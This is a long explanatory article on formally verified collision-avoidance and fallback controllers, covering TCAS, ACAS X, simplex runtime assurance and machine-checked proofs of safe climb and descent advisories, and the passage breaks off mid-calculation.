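# Formally verified fallback controllers for collision avoidance, from aircraft to ground vehicles

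## What does a collision-avoidance controller do, and what does it mean to prove one safe?

A collision-avoidance controller monitors the traffic or obstacles around a vehicle and responds when a collision threatens. Some only advise a human operator, but a fallback controller runs beside a more complex controller, such as a human pilot or learned software, and overrides it when only certain actions can still prevent the crash. If a fallback controller is wrong, there is no other backup, so some engineers want a mathematical proof of its safety as well as a record of successful tests. Researchers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), in Maryland, built one for aircraft from proofs that a computer had checked step by step. They also used the method to make flight tests of autonomous aircraft safe, and in 2023 they reported a version on a one-fifth-scale car. It is not yet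 known whether the method can work for full-size cars.

### How TCAS and ACAS X warn a pilot

Large airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). The US Congress required it after an airliner and a private aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, in 1986. According to a booklet from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), TCAS sends radio interrogations to the transponders of nearby aircraft, the same beacons that answer air traffic control radar, and calculates each aircraft's range, altitude and bearing from the replies. It cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder. Dividing the range by the closing speed gives the time left until closest approach. For example, two aircraft 4 nautical miles apart and closing at 480 knots have 30 seconds. Engineers call the aircraft that carries the system the ownship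 and the other one the intruder.

The crew first hears a traffic advisory, which prompts them to look for the intruder. If the threat persists, they hear a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb at 1,500 ft/min or more". According to FAA slides (2012), the traffic advisory comes 20 to 48 seconds before closest approach and the resolution advisory 15 to 35 seconds before, depending on altitude, with the aim of passing 300 to 700 ft above or below the intruder. TCAS never instructs a pilot to turn.

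*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes how TCAS allows for the time a pilot takes to respond. TCAS extends both flight paths in straight lines and models a pilot who does nothing for 5 seconds and then accelerates vertically at 0.25 g. It compares a climb with a descent, picks the direction that gives more separation, and then selects the lowest vertical rate that still gives enough separation. With 15 seconds to go, a pilot who starts from level flight and responds this way gains roughly 210 ft in a 1,500 ft/min climb, compared with about 335 ft for one who reacts instantly.

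Hundreds of hand-tuned details surround this core, but they did not cover every situation. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, one pilot followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend while TCAS was telling him to climb, and hit an aircraft whose pilot was following TCAS's instruction to descend. The logic did not allow TCAS to reverse its instructions, which would have prevented the collision.

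ACAS X, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X, is the FAA's successor to TCAS. Its designers at Lincoln Laboratory, an MIT research centre, replaced TCAS's rules with a table of numbers that a computer calculates in advance. They start from a Markov decision process, a model in which the present state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of the next state. Each state combines the aircraft's positions and velocities, and the full problem may need 10 million states. The designers assign a large penalty to a near mid-air collision, a small penalty to every advisory, and further penalties to reversing or strengthening an advisory.

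The computer then works backwards from the moment of potential collision, where the penalty for each state is obvious. One time step earlier, the expected penalty for "climb" is the penalty for alerting plus the average penalty of the states a climb may lead to, weighted by their probabilities. The computer calculates the same total for the other actions, records the action with the lowest total and moves another step back. In 2012 the whole calculation took ten minutes on a desktop machine. Once a second in flight, the system estimates the current state and looks up the advisory. The estimate is a spread of probabilities because the sensors are noisy.

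Some of the resulting logic surprised engineers who had worked on TCAS for years. When the two aircraft are nearly level with each other, for example, the best policy can be to wait and see which one ends up higher before issuing an advisory. But any faults in the model carry over into the table. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, observe that logic optimised for a pilot who always responds in the same way can be less safe when real pilots respond differently, which is why the ACAS X model includes a range of response delays. The model for the 2012 version left out approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, where the system issued 38% more advisories than TCAS.

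The event that carries the large penalty is a near mid-air collision (NMAC). *Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Flight Test Results with ACAS Xr*, a NASA paper by Rorie and Smith, gives the usual definition: two aircraft come within 500 ft of each other horizontally and 100 ft vertically. The intruder must therefore stay out of a flat cylinder around the ownship, 1,000 ft across and 200 ft tall. An NMAC can happen without the aircraft touching. Since every collision is also an NMAC, a proof that rules out NMACs rules out collisions too.

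### What testing shows and what a proof shows

Most of the evidence for TCAS and ACAS X comes from simulation. The Lincoln Laboratory team replayed more than 100,000 encounters from radar records, generated others with the statistics of real airspace, and added unusually difficult ones. They compared systems by risk ratio, the probability of an NMAC with the system divided by the probability without it. In 2012 the ratio was 0.048 for ACAS X and 0.090 for TCAS, though these are early results for a design that engineers have since revised. According to the FAA's booklet, there are less than a tenth as many NMACs with TCAS as without it, although TCAS will cause a few that would not otherwise have happened. The conditions it lists for this benefit are that the intruder reports its altitude accurately and does not manoeuvre so as to defeat the advisory, and that the pilot responds as the designers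 expected.

A risk ratio is calculated from a sample of encounters. If the sample resembles real encounters, the ratio applies to real flights too, and more runs make it more precise. MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, a page from a Massachusetts computing centre, reports billions of virtual test flight hours. But positions and speeds vary continuously, so a narrow range of dangerous combinations could still lie between the simulated ones. *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, a 2014 paper, tried formal probabilistic verification, which analyses the probabilities in a model mathematically instead of sampling from it.

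A proof of safety starts from a model, which gives equations for how the vehicles move and limits on what each may do. The proof establishes that none of the infinitely many cases within those limits ends in a collision, but it doesn't cover cases outside them. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) criticise earlier analyses of TCAS and ACAS X for assuming severe restrictions on the intruder's manoeuvres, which limited the value of their guarantees in real encounters. Whether real intruders keep to a model's limits still has to be measured.

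### A car and a wall

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial by Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), uses a car driving straight at a wall to show how such a proof works. A car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything but is clearly not safe, so safety has to mean that the car can still stop before it hits the wall.

Write d for the distance to the wall, v for the speed and b for the deceleration that the brakes provide. Stopping takes a distance of v²/(2b), so the car can stop in time if

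v² ≤ 2bd.

During braking, the distance d shrinks at rate v and the speed v shrinks at rate b, so the margin 2bd − v² changes at the rate −2bv + 2vb, which is zero. If the margin is not negative when braking begins, it therefore stays that way until the car stops. Then 2bd is always at least v², so d cannot be negative either. This is a complete proof for every starting speed and distance that give a nonnegative margin.

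A real controller makes its decisions at intervals, while the car moves all the time. A model that joins discrete decisions to continuous motion is a hybrid system. Suppose the controller checks the distance at least every T seconds, and the car may accelerate at up to A in between. Letting it accelerate is safe only if it could do so for the whole interval and still stop, which works out as

d ≥ v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(AT²/2 + vT).

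A car travelling at 20 m/s needs a little over 54 m to stop if it can brake at 5 m/s² and accelerate at 2 m/s², and its controller runs a check every half second. The simple formula gave 40 m.

Nobody knows exactly how strong a car's brakes are on a given day, so the model uses nondeterminism. It leaves a quantity free within stated bounds, and the proof must hold for every value in them. Let the real deceleration be any a that is at least b, even one that varies during the stop. The margin now changes at the rate 2v(a − b), which is never negative, so the proof still holds. If the brakes manage only 2 m/s² on ice, the car needs 100 m to stop, and a proof that assumed at least 5 m/s² does not cover this case. Lowering the bound to 2 m/s² would cover it, but the controller would then also brake 100 m from the wall on a dry road, where 40 m would be enough. Much of the difficulty with ground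 vehicles comes from this choice between covering poor conditions and braking too early in good ones.

The aircraft proofs are far longer than three lines of algebra, and people make mistakes in long proofs. A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules and rejects any step that does not follow. KeYmaera X is designed for hybrid systems, while Coq and PVS are general tools. A person usually still has to supply the idea, which for the car was to look at the margin. No proof assistant can check that 5 m/s² is the right number for the car. The ACAS X safety proofs have the same structure as the car's, with a pilot who responds late in place of the brakes and the NMAC drum in place of the wall.

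### The simplex architecture

Proving an entire autopilot safe in this way is usually out of reach, especially when part of it is a neural network. The simplex architecture, which came from factories, is a way around the problem. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant whose research department had found a better process. The line manager would not install it, because the last change to the control code had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars. Running several copies of the software and taking a majority vote does not help, because the old copies outvote an upgraded minority, while a bug in an upgraded majority makes the plant fail.

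Simplex runs two different controllers, and only the simpler one needs to be trustworthy. Their outputs can differ as long as both meet the safety requirements, just as an oxygen mask can stand in for a pressurised cabin. Simplex monitors the physical plant, whose states its designers sort into operational states, mishap states in which damage occurs, and hazardous states in between. Leaving the operational states triggers the safety device before a mishap occurs. In today's terms, a primary controller of any complexity does the normal work, and a fallback controller takes over when a monitor detects danger. Crenshaw (2008) describes the result as a system with the safety of one algorithm and the features of the other. Lecture slides from Purdue University give the example of the Boeing 777, whose flight controls pair a new, sophisticated primary controller with an older one derived from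 the 747.

Runtime assurance is the broader name for monitoring a controller in operation and overriding it when it is about to break a safety limit. Hobbs and colleagues treat simplex as the family of such systems that switches outright from the primary controller to a fallback. Its main advantage is that the safety argument does not depend on the primary, so engineers can replace the primary without redoing the proof. They add that engineers should still have some confidence in the primary.

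A system of this kind saved an F-16 in May 2016, when the primary controller, in this case a student pilot, passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 ft to under 8,000 ft in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the jet less than 3,000 ft above the ground.

TCAS has a monitor but no automatic switch, because the pilot can ignore its advisory. APL's controller has both, and its monitor is derived from the proofs.

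### ACAS X in late 2026

ACAS X now has versions for airliners (ACAS Xa), large uncrewed aircraft (Xu), small uncrewed aircraft (sXu) and rotorcraft (Xr). Its adoption on airliners has been slow. According to undated FAA slides, made no later than May 2025, the equipment standard for Xa took effect in February 2020 and the agency stopped accepting new TCAS II applications in March 2022, but it had certified no Xa equipment. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Next-Gen Collision Avoidance Act* (2026), a bill drafted in January, would give the FAA 180 days to write a plan for deploying the ACAS X family, which suggests that its sponsors thought deployment was lagging.

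The uncrewed version, Xu, has advanced this year. The *FAA Status Report* (2026) from RTCA, which writes the technical standards, links the Xu standard to an FAA order on detect-and-avoid equipment signed on 26 February. The rotorcraft version is still in development. In October 2023, NASA pilots flew 33 test encounters with it over Long Island Sound, and in some, software carried out the advisory automatically. Rorie and Smith report that the pilots never overrode an advisory, although they judged several unacceptable.

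Congress has meanwhile concentrated on surveillance. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The airliner's warning system was working but gave no manoeuvre instruction because of its built-in altitude limits, according to UA.News' *US lawmakers agree to require air traffic data equipment* (2026). The February text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *ALERT Act* (2026) would have the FAA study whether ACAS Xa could issue advisories at lower altitudes. CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz with families* reports that on 17 November negotiators announced an agreement in principle to require ADS-B In, equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast. The requirement is not yet law.

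The logic itself also changes at low altitude near an airport. In April 2026, Reliable Robotics, a Californian developer of autonomous aircraft, announced flights in which a Cessna Caravan flew into Hollister Municipal Airport, commanded by a remote pilot about 50 miles away, while a smaller Cessna flew converging paths. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Reliable Robotics completes FAA contract for detect-and-avoid data collection flights* (2026) reports as a key finding that the output of ACAS X differed between en-route and terminal airspace. In AIN's *Reliable Completes FAA Detect-and-avoid Flight Tests Near Airports*, the company says this matches how instrument-rated crews adjust around visual traffic.

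The difference is deliberate, at least in the rotorcraft version that NASA flew. In its configuration for remote pilots, the horizontal threshold for alerting shrinks from 4,000 ft to 1,500 ft near an airport, and the system stops giving instructions to turn, because frequent alerts and wide turns would disrupt the traffic pattern. A proof about the en-route advisories therefore doesn't cover the terminal ones, which need to be modeled and proved too.

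## How do you prove that an instruction to climb or descend is safe?

For the car and the wall, the proof compared the distance available with the distance needed to stop. For an advisory such as "climb at 1,500 ft/min or more", the question is whether the ownship gains more than 100 ft before the intruder reaches it. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, a group of logicians at Carnegie Mellon University and engineers at APL, turned that question into machine-checked theorems in three papers. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015) gave the first proofs. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015) compared the results with the whole ACAS X table. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016) extended the proofs to advisories that the system corrects later.

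### One encounter, worked by hand

Two aircraft fly level and head-on at the same altitude, 8,000 ft apart and closing at 800 ft/s. They come within 500 ft of each other after 7,500/800 = 9.4 s and stay within 500 ft for 1.25 s as they pass. During that time the ownship has to be more than 100 ft above or below the intruder.

The system tells the ownship to climb at 1,500 ft/min (25 ft/s), and the pilot responds at once with a vertical acceleration of g/4, about 8 ft/s², reaching 25 ft/s in 3.1 s. An aircraft that climbed at 25 ft/s from the first instant would gain 234 ft in 9.4 s, but the gradual start reduces that by 39 ft. The ownship therefore gains about 195 ft, and the gap keeps widening because it is still climbing, so the advisory is safe.

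If the pilot flies level for 5 s before responding, the longest delay the ACAS X designers allow for a first advisory, the ownship has only 4.4 s to climb and gains about 70 ft before the intruder enters the NMAC drum. The intruder stays there for over a second, until the ownship has climbed past 100 ft. The aircraft might well not collide, but an NMAC has occurred, so the advisory has failed. A pilot flying level can wait at most 3.8 s. For a pilot who takes 5 s, the advisory has to come when the aircraft are still about 8,900 ft apart.

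This settles one encounter and two pilots. A proof has to settle every range, closing speed, altitude and permitted response at once.

### What the model leaves out

Jeannin and colleagues make the problem manageable by restricting how the aircraft move. Neither aircraft turns or changes its horizontal speed. The intruder may climb or descend at a constant rate, and only the ownship may accelerate vertically. They also assume that there is one intruder, that it has no collision-avoidance system of its own, and that the ownship knows both aircraft's positions and velocities exactly.

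Jeannin and colleagues justify assuming straight-line flight on the grounds that most planes fly straight most of the time. That is true of flight in general, but less obviously true in the seconds before a near-collision, when the other pilot may have seen the ownship and started to manoeuvre.

If both aircraft fly straight at constant horizontal speed, the intruder also moves horizontally in a straight line at constant speed relative to the ownship, and passes it at some sideways distance n. If n is more than 500 ft, no NMAC is possible at any altitude. Otherwise the line cuts through the drum, and by Pythagoras' theorem the half-width of the cut is √(500² − n²). An intruder that will pass 300 ft to one side is therefore equivalent to a head-on one with a drum of radius 400 ft. Jeannin and colleagues proved this reduction in KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X, so they then needed to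 consider only two aircraft approaching each other in a vertical plane.

### The safe region as a formula

Let r be the range, s the closing speed, and h the intruder's height above the ownship. Let v be the ownship's climb rate relative to the intruder, u the climb rate the advisory asks for, and a₀ the least acceleration a complying pilot uses, normally g/4. The slowest response that still counts as compliance is to accelerate at exactly a₀ until the climb rate reaches u and then to hold it. Jeannin and colleagues call this path the nominal trajectory. After t seconds it has taken the ownship up by

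H(t) = vt + a₀t²/2 while the aircraft is still accelerating, and

H(t) = ut − (u − v)²/(2a₀) from then on.

The second line is the hand calculation above, with 39 ft as the subtracted term. Any pilot who complies more vigorously ends up higher. An intruder that stays clear of the underside of the drum all along the nominal trajectory is therefore clear of every other compliant path too. This gives the safe region of a climb advisory, which we can call L:

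for every time t ≥ 0, either |r − st| > 500 or h < H(t) − 100.

A climb advisory is safe if, at every future moment, the intruder is either more than 500 ft away horizontally or more than 100 ft below the nominal trajectory. Within 500 ft horizontally, the safe region contains no points above the trajectory, because the advisory sets only a minimum climb rate. A pilot who climbs gently might miss an intruder 300 ft above the ownship, but a pilot who climbs hard would fly into it. The condition for descent advisories is the mirror image.

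A computer cannot check "every time t" one instant at a time, so Jeannin and colleagues also worked out the boundary of L by hand. They followed the corners of the drum as it moves along the nominal trajectory, which gave six cases. For a climb with the intruder far enough away that the ownship finishes accelerating first, the condition is

h < u(r − 500)/s − (u − v)²/(2a₀) − 100.

In the worked encounter, the right-hand side is 234 − 39 − 100, or about 95 ft. The intruder is at h = 0, so the advisory passes, and it would still pass with the intruder 90 ft higher. With the 5 s delay in level flight, the right-hand side drops to about −30 ft and the advisory fails.

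The version of the region with "every time t" is easier to use in a proof, while the version with six cases takes only arithmetic to evaluate. Jeannin and colleagues first tried to prove safety directly from the six cases and found it much harder, so they proved safety for the "every time t" version and then proved the two equivalent.

### The theorem and its invariant

To turn this argument into something a machine can check, the team wrote it in differential dynamic logic, a language for statements about hybrid systems that the proof assistant KeYmaera X implements. With only climb advisories, and with some routine conditions on the constants left out, the theorem is

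```
L → [ ( ( ?true ∪ (u := ∗; ?L) );
        a := ∗;
        { r′ = −s, h′ = −v, v′ = a  &  v ≥ u or a ≥ a₀ }
      )∗ ] ( |r| > 500 or |h| > 100 )
```

The square brackets enclose a program that describes the encounter. A statement of the form P → [program] Q means that if P holds at the start, then Q holds after every possible run of the program. Here P is "the intruder is in the safe region of the current advisory" and Q is "there is no NMAC". A run may stop at any moment, so if Q holds at the end of every run, it also holds at every moment along the way.

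In the program, ∪ is a choice between two branches. On the left branch, the collision-avoidance system keeps its current advisory, and the test ?true always succeeds. On the right branch, it picks any new climb rate (u := ∗), and the test ?L then discards every run in which the intruder is outside the safe region of the new advisory. The pilot then picks any acceleration (a := ∗), and the aircraft fly according to the differential equations in braces, where a prime marks a rate of change. The condition after & describes compliance: either the ownship has already reached the advised rate, or it is accelerating towards it at a₀ or more. The final ∗ lets the whole sequence repeat any number of times.

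A loop that may repeat forever cannot be checked one pass at a time, so the proof needs an invariant, a statement that is true at the start, stays true after each pass, and implies the desired conclusion. For the car, the invariant was the margin condition 2bd − v² ≥ 0. For the advisory, it is the safe region L itself, and the argument has three parts.

The theorem assumes that L holds at the start. L also implies that there is no NMAC now, because at t = 0 its definition requires the intruder to be either more than 500 ft away or more than 100 ft below.

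The main step is to show that flying preserves L. After a few seconds of compliant flight, the ownship is at or above the point that the nominal trajectory would have reached, and it is climbing at least as fast. A new nominal trajectory calculated from this position and speed therefore lies on or above the rest of the old one, so an intruder that was clear of the old trajectory is also clear of the new one. Changing the advisory also preserves L, because the new advisory has to pass the test ?L.

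KeYmaera X checks each of these steps and reduces them to inequalities between polynomials. With 18 variables, general algorithms for such inequalities take too long, so Jeannin and colleagues spent most of their effort simplifying them by hand. The commercial program Mathematica then decided each inequality, so anyone who relies on the theorem also relies on Mathematica. Jeannin and colleagues report that the first version of the basic proof took 310 steps and 76 seconds to check, and that the version with a delayed pilot took 1,835 steps.

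The theorem applies to any system that issues only advisories that pass the test. It does not establish whether the ACAS X table meets this condition.

### Late pilots and silence

To model a pilot who responds late, Jeannin and colleagues add a clock to the program. Until the delay ends, the pilot may accelerate up or down by any amount up to a fixed limit. The nominal trajectory now starts with the pilot's worst case, which for a climb advisory is accelerating downward at that limit for the whole delay.

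This makes a large difference. In the worked encounter, a pilot who flies level for 5 s needs the advisory at a range of about 8,900 ft. If the pilot may instead accelerate vertically at up to g/3, the limit the team used for its 2015 comparison, then after 5 s the ownship may be 134 ft lower and descending at 3,200 ft/min, and the advisory has to come at about 24,300 ft. Most pilots will not do this, and the team concedes that an even larger limit, g/2, may be unrealistic. But a proof that covers every response within the limit has to cover this one.

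The same method also applies when the system issues no advisory. ACAS X can update its advice once a second. Issuing no advisory for a second is safe if some advisory would still be safe after that second plus the pilot's delay. So "clear of conflict" has a safe region like any other message, and an engineer can test whether the system waited too long to issue an advisory.

### Comparing the safe regions with the ACAS X table

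The most direct proof would put the ACAS X table itself into the program and show that the result never leads to an NMAC, but this would involve far too many cases for a theorem prover of this kind. The table divides a five-dimensional space of encounters into 29,212,664 regions, and within each one the system interpolates between the stored scores to find the best advisory. The table also changes with each version of ACAS X, so a proof about one version would not guarantee that the next is safe. The safe regions carry over between versions because they contain symbols instead of fixed numbers.

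The team therefore compared the table with the regions point by point. The table stores its scores at grid points called cut points, each with a particular range, closing speed, angle, altitude difference, pair of vertical speeds and previous advisory. At each cut point, a program looks up the advisory with the best score and checks it against the formula. If that advisory fails, the program tries the others. If one of them passes, the point is a counterexample, because ACAS X could have given provably safe advice and did not. If none passes, the point is unresolvable, because no advisory the table could have chosen was provably safe.

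| ACAS X version | Cut points examined | Test | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 12 (July 2014) | 4,461,600, all head-on | safe region, no delay | 32,782 |
| Run 13 | 648,591,384,375 | safe region, 3 s delay | 15,160,434,734 |
| Run 13 | 648,591,384,375 | allowing one later correction, 16 settings | 32 to 899 million |

For run 13 with a 3 s delay, Jeannin and colleagues report that 97.7% of the cut points were either safe or unresolvable, and 2.3% were counterexamples. The 97.7% includes points at which no advisory was safe, about 11.6 billion of them on the 2016 count for the same delay and acceleration limit. The denominator also makes counterexamples look rarer. Jeannin and colleagues explain that their 2016 check against the plain safe regions applied only to the roughly 196 billion points with no advisory already in force. The roughly 15 billion counterexamples in that check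 are about 8% of those points.

Neither percentage is the probability of an event in flight, because the designers placed the cut points more densely where encounters are dangerous, and most flights never come near those states. For example, the cut points are every 50 ft when the aircraft are within 400 ft vertically.

The individual counterexamples were more useful than the totals. In one, the intruder is 4,000 ft away, 600 ft higher, and descending at 1,500 ft/min, while the ownship climbs at 1,980 ft/min. They are closing at 200 ft/s, so they meet in 20 s. If both keep their vertical speeds, the ownship climbs 660 ft, the intruder descends 500 ft, and they pass 560 ft apart. The table advised "do not climb". A pilot who levels off at g/4 gains only another 68 ft, and the intruder arrives 32 ft above. The advisory causes the NMAC, unless ACAS X changes it in time. The ACAS X team had found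 the same fault independently by simulation. Jeannin and colleagues report that, in a similar case, the engineers traced the cause to how the table estimated the time until the aircraft meet, and began to improve that estimate.

Other counterexamples are much less alarming. In one, ACAS X issues no alert while an intruder 1,000 ft above descends at 3,000 ft/min. If the ownship climbs for a second and then receives an order to descend, the intruder clips the rear edge of the drum 24 s later at a vertical separation of 99.84 ft, 2 inches inside the NMAC limit. The safe regions are also sufficient but not necessary conditions, so some advisories that fail the test could never lead to an NMAC.

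The comparison also covers only the cut points and not the space between them, where interpolation can make an advisory the best choice even if it is not the best at any corner of the cell. It ignores the adjustments that ACAS X makes in flight, such as those for nearby ground or for coordination with another equipped aircraft. Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison a thorough test of the table and not a verification. That seems right, because the theorem is about the safe regions, and the evidence for the table, though very extensive, is not a proof.

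The team discussed with the designers how to use the regions in ACAS X. One option was to penalise advisories outside the safe regions when calculating the table. Another was to check each advisory in flight and replace any that failed, which is close to what a fallback controller does.

### Advisories that a later advisory can correct

Many of the counterexamples did not worry the designers. ACAS X is meant to avoid disturbing pilots, so early in an encounter it often gives a mild instruction, such as "do not descend", and strengthens it only if the threat persists. The mild instruction is unsafe if pilots follow it indefinitely. If the worked encounter starts from 20,000 ft instead, "do not descend" permits level flight, which ends in an NMAC, so the advisory is outside its safe region. But there are 24 s to go, and nobody intends to leave it in force that long. The team ran many of the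 counterexamples through the full system, and later advisories resolved many of those, but not all.

Jeannin and colleagues introduced a weaker requirement. An advisory is safeable if it is safe, or if a later advisory can still make the encounter safe. To test this, they determine where the ownship could be after a short time ε, such as 7 s. This requires an upper limit on the pilot's response as well as a lower one, because the pilot might climb too high for a later descent to work. The typical upper limits are an acceleration of g/2 and a climb rate of 10,000 ft/min. The ownship must then stay between a lowest and a highest path.

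An advisory to climb is safeable if there is no near mid-air collision (NMAC) before time ε and one of two follow-up advisories works. The first is the strongest climb, which must clear the intruder even from the lowest path the original advisory allows. The second is the strongest descent, which must clear the intruder even from the highest path. In the encounter from 20,000 ft, "Do not descend" is safeable because an ownship that has flown level for 7 s still has 17 s left, and a climb to 1,500 ft/min then gains about 400 ft.

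The invariant must include the time remaining, because an advisory that is good for ε seconds is good for only ε − t seconds once the pilot has followed it for t seconds. The team made this change and verified the proof in KeYmaera X. They did not formally prove that the system can always find another safeable advisory when the time runs out, although they designed the regions to ensure it. The test is also stricter than necessary, because it requires one follow-up advisory, fixed in advance, to work from every position the ownship might be in, whereas ACAS X can choose the follow-up after observing the ownship's actual position.

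The new requirement reduced the counterexamples from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed pilot delay and acceleration. Checking all the cut points for all 16 settings took about 8 days on a 480-core cluster. A longer delay does not always produce more counterexamples, because it also leaves more points with no safe alternative, and those count as unresolvable instead.

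The remaining cases are more serious because a later advisory may come too late. In one example, both aircraft are descending, 1,500 ft apart horizontally and 300 ft vertically, and closing at only 90 ft/s. The ownship is descending at 2,000 ft/min, and the table's advice is to keep descending. ACAS X can order a descent of at most 2,500 ft/min, which adds too little speed to get clear, and the slow closure keeps the aircraft near each other for several seconds. A climb at the start would have worked. The team turned such cases into short test encounters and gave them to the ACAS X designers.

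### An intruder that manoeuvres

All of this assumes that the intruder keeps flying straight. Cleaveland and colleagues, who criticised this assumption, replaced the hybrid system with a hybrid game, in which the ownship and the intruder make separate choices. They used differential game logic, which extends differential dynamic logic with one operator, a raised d, that gives the ownship the choices inside it. The ownship picks its acceleration to avoid the NMAC. After the ownship has committed itself, the intruder may pick any acceleration up to a limit c and change it as often as it likes. The intruder chooses second because ACAS X tracks its position and velocity but not its acceleration, so the ownship cannot count on seeing a manoeuvre as it starts.

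A theorem now has the form "the ownship has a winning strategy". For a climb, the strategy is to accelerate at a₀ + c until the relative climb rate reaches the advised value, and then at c. Whatever the intruder does, the gap between the two aircraft opens at least as fast as in the original model. The safe region L is therefore the same, as long as it is written in terms of relative height and speed, and it is again the invariant.

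The formula is unchanged in this more general case, but the same safe region now requires a more capable ownship. If the intruder in the worked encounter can accelerate at g/8, the ownship has to accelerate at 3g/8 instead of g/4 to keep the 195 ft margin. If it can manage only g/4, half of that is used to cancel the intruder's manoeuvre, and the guaranteed gap shrinks to about 157 ft.

The climb rate is a bigger problem. Under this strategy, the ownship keeps accelerating even after it reaches the advised rate, in case the intruder is still accelerating towards it. By the time the aircraft are 500 ft apart, the ownship is climbing at about 3,800 ft/min, although the pilot was told to climb at 1,500 and the strongest climb in ACAS X is 2,500. The simplest game model does not limit how fast the ownship may climb.

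The version that combines vertical manoeuvres with later advisories does limit the climb rate relative to the intruder. It also sets a tighter condition on acceleration, requiring the ownship's upper limit to exceed a₀ + 2c. With the usual values of g/2 for the upper limit and g/4 for a₀, c must be less than g/8. A pilot who obeys an ordinary ACAS X advisory accelerates at g/4, so the proof does not cover an intruder that is following an advisory from its own collision-avoidance system, which is one of the most likely reasons for an intruder to manoeuvre.

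In the original theorem, every response that complies with the advisory is safe, but the game version guarantees only that at least one safe response exists, and the pilot has to fly it. A pilot who hears "climb at 1,500 ft/min or more" may pull the standard g/4, which complies but is not guaranteed to be safe against an intruder that is also climbing. The game models also leave out the reaction delay that mattered so much above. Both objections are much weaker for software that flies the strategy itself, which is one reason the result may be more useful for an automatic controller than for a pilot.

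For horizontal manoeuvres, Cleaveland and colleagues let the intruder vary the closing speed between zero and a maximum, but not turn round and chase the ownship. The safe region has to hold for every speed in that range. In the worked encounter, if the closing speed could rise to 1,000 ft/s, the ownship would have only 7.5 s and would gain about 149 ft, still enough for the climb to be safe. At 1,500 ft/s it would gain 86 ft, which is not enough. A system that allows for higher closing speeds has to alert earlier, even for the many intruders that never speed up.

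The proofs also grow quickly as the models become more general. The basic game, in which the intruder flies straight, takes 163 proof steps and 18 seconds to check. Adding a vertically manoeuvring intruder and later advisories raises this to 2,782 steps and more than 23 minutes. Nobody has yet combined a horizontally manoeuvring intruder with later advisories in this framework. The ownship never turns in any of the seven models. APL's researchers worked on proofs in which both aircraft's accelerations vary within bounds.

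## How do the proofs cover uncertain acceleration and turns?

The climb theorem covers every pilot who complies with an advisory, but it assumes that the intruder never manoeuvres and the ownship never turns. The first assumption fails if both aircraft carry ACAS X, because both pilots then receive advisories and manoeuvre.

A fallback controller must also account for pilots who obey the same advisory in different ways. Ten seconds after an order to climb at 1,500 ft/min or more, a pilot who started in level flight, accelerated at g/4 and stopped accelerating at 1,500 ft/min has climbed about 210 ft. One who accelerated at g/2 the whole time has climbed about 800 ft. A controller that assumed one fixed acceleration would mispredict the altitude of at least one of them.

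### An envelope of altitudes

In 2013 a group at APL became the independent verification team for ACAS X. Its members and Jeannin later wrote a new proof in Coq that lets both aircraft accelerate unpredictably. Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues (2017), in *Formally Verified Safe Vertical Maneuvers for Non-deterministic, Accelerating Aircraft Dynamics*, start from the fact that an NMAC requires the aircraft to be too close horizontally and vertically at the same time. Given the time windows in which the aircraft might be within 500 ft horizontally, the vertical proof only has to show that they stay more than 100 ft apart in height during those windows.

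The vertical motion consists of manoeuvres, each with a duration, a target range of climb rates and four limits on acceleration. A pilot whose climb rate is below the range must accelerate upward, by at least one limit and at most another, and a pilot whose climb rate is above it must accelerate downward in the same way. Inside the range, the pilot may use any acceleration between the strongest push and the strongest pull, as long as the climb rate stays in the range. The acceleration may change from moment to moment.

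With suitable numbers, this template can describe level flight, obedience to an advisory, or a pilot who has not yet reacted and might do anything. Kouskoulas and colleagues proved that an aircraft following the rules moves towards its target range and stays there once inside.

They then proved that the aircraft's altitude always lies between two limiting paths. The upper path uses the greatest climb that the rules permit at every moment, and the lower path the least. For the pilot told to climb at 1,500 ft/min, with limits of g/2 on acceleration and 10,000 ft/min on climb rate, the paths are at about 86 and 200 ft after 5 s, and 210 and 800 ft after 10 s. The aircraft's actual path may be irregular, but each limiting path is a parabola followed by a straight line.

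An encounter usually needs several manoeuvres in a row, such as a delay, a climb and then a stronger climb. The edges of each envelope start where those of the previous one ended. However, an aircraft cannot change its acceleration instantly, and one manoeuvre may end with the pilot pulling up while the next requires a push down. Kouskoulas and colleagues therefore insert a short extra manoeuvre between the two. Its limits permit everything that either of them permits. The intruder's envelope can also begin as a range of altitudes instead of a point, to allow for error in the measured height.

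### A check without a search

To test an encounter, a computer subtracts the highest possible path of the lower aircraft from the lowest possible path of the upper one. The difference is a polynomial of degree at most two, so the computer can use the formula for its roots to determine whether it stays above 100 ft for the whole time window, without testing individual flights.

Take the worked encounter again, in which the aircraft are within 500 ft horizontally from 9.4 s to 10.6 s. Now let the intruder accelerate up or down by as much as g/8, about 4 ft/s². Its highest path after t seconds is 2t². If the ownship's pilot climbs at 1,500 ft/min, the lowest path is 25t − 39, and the gap less the 100 ft for the drum is

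−2t² + 25t − 139,

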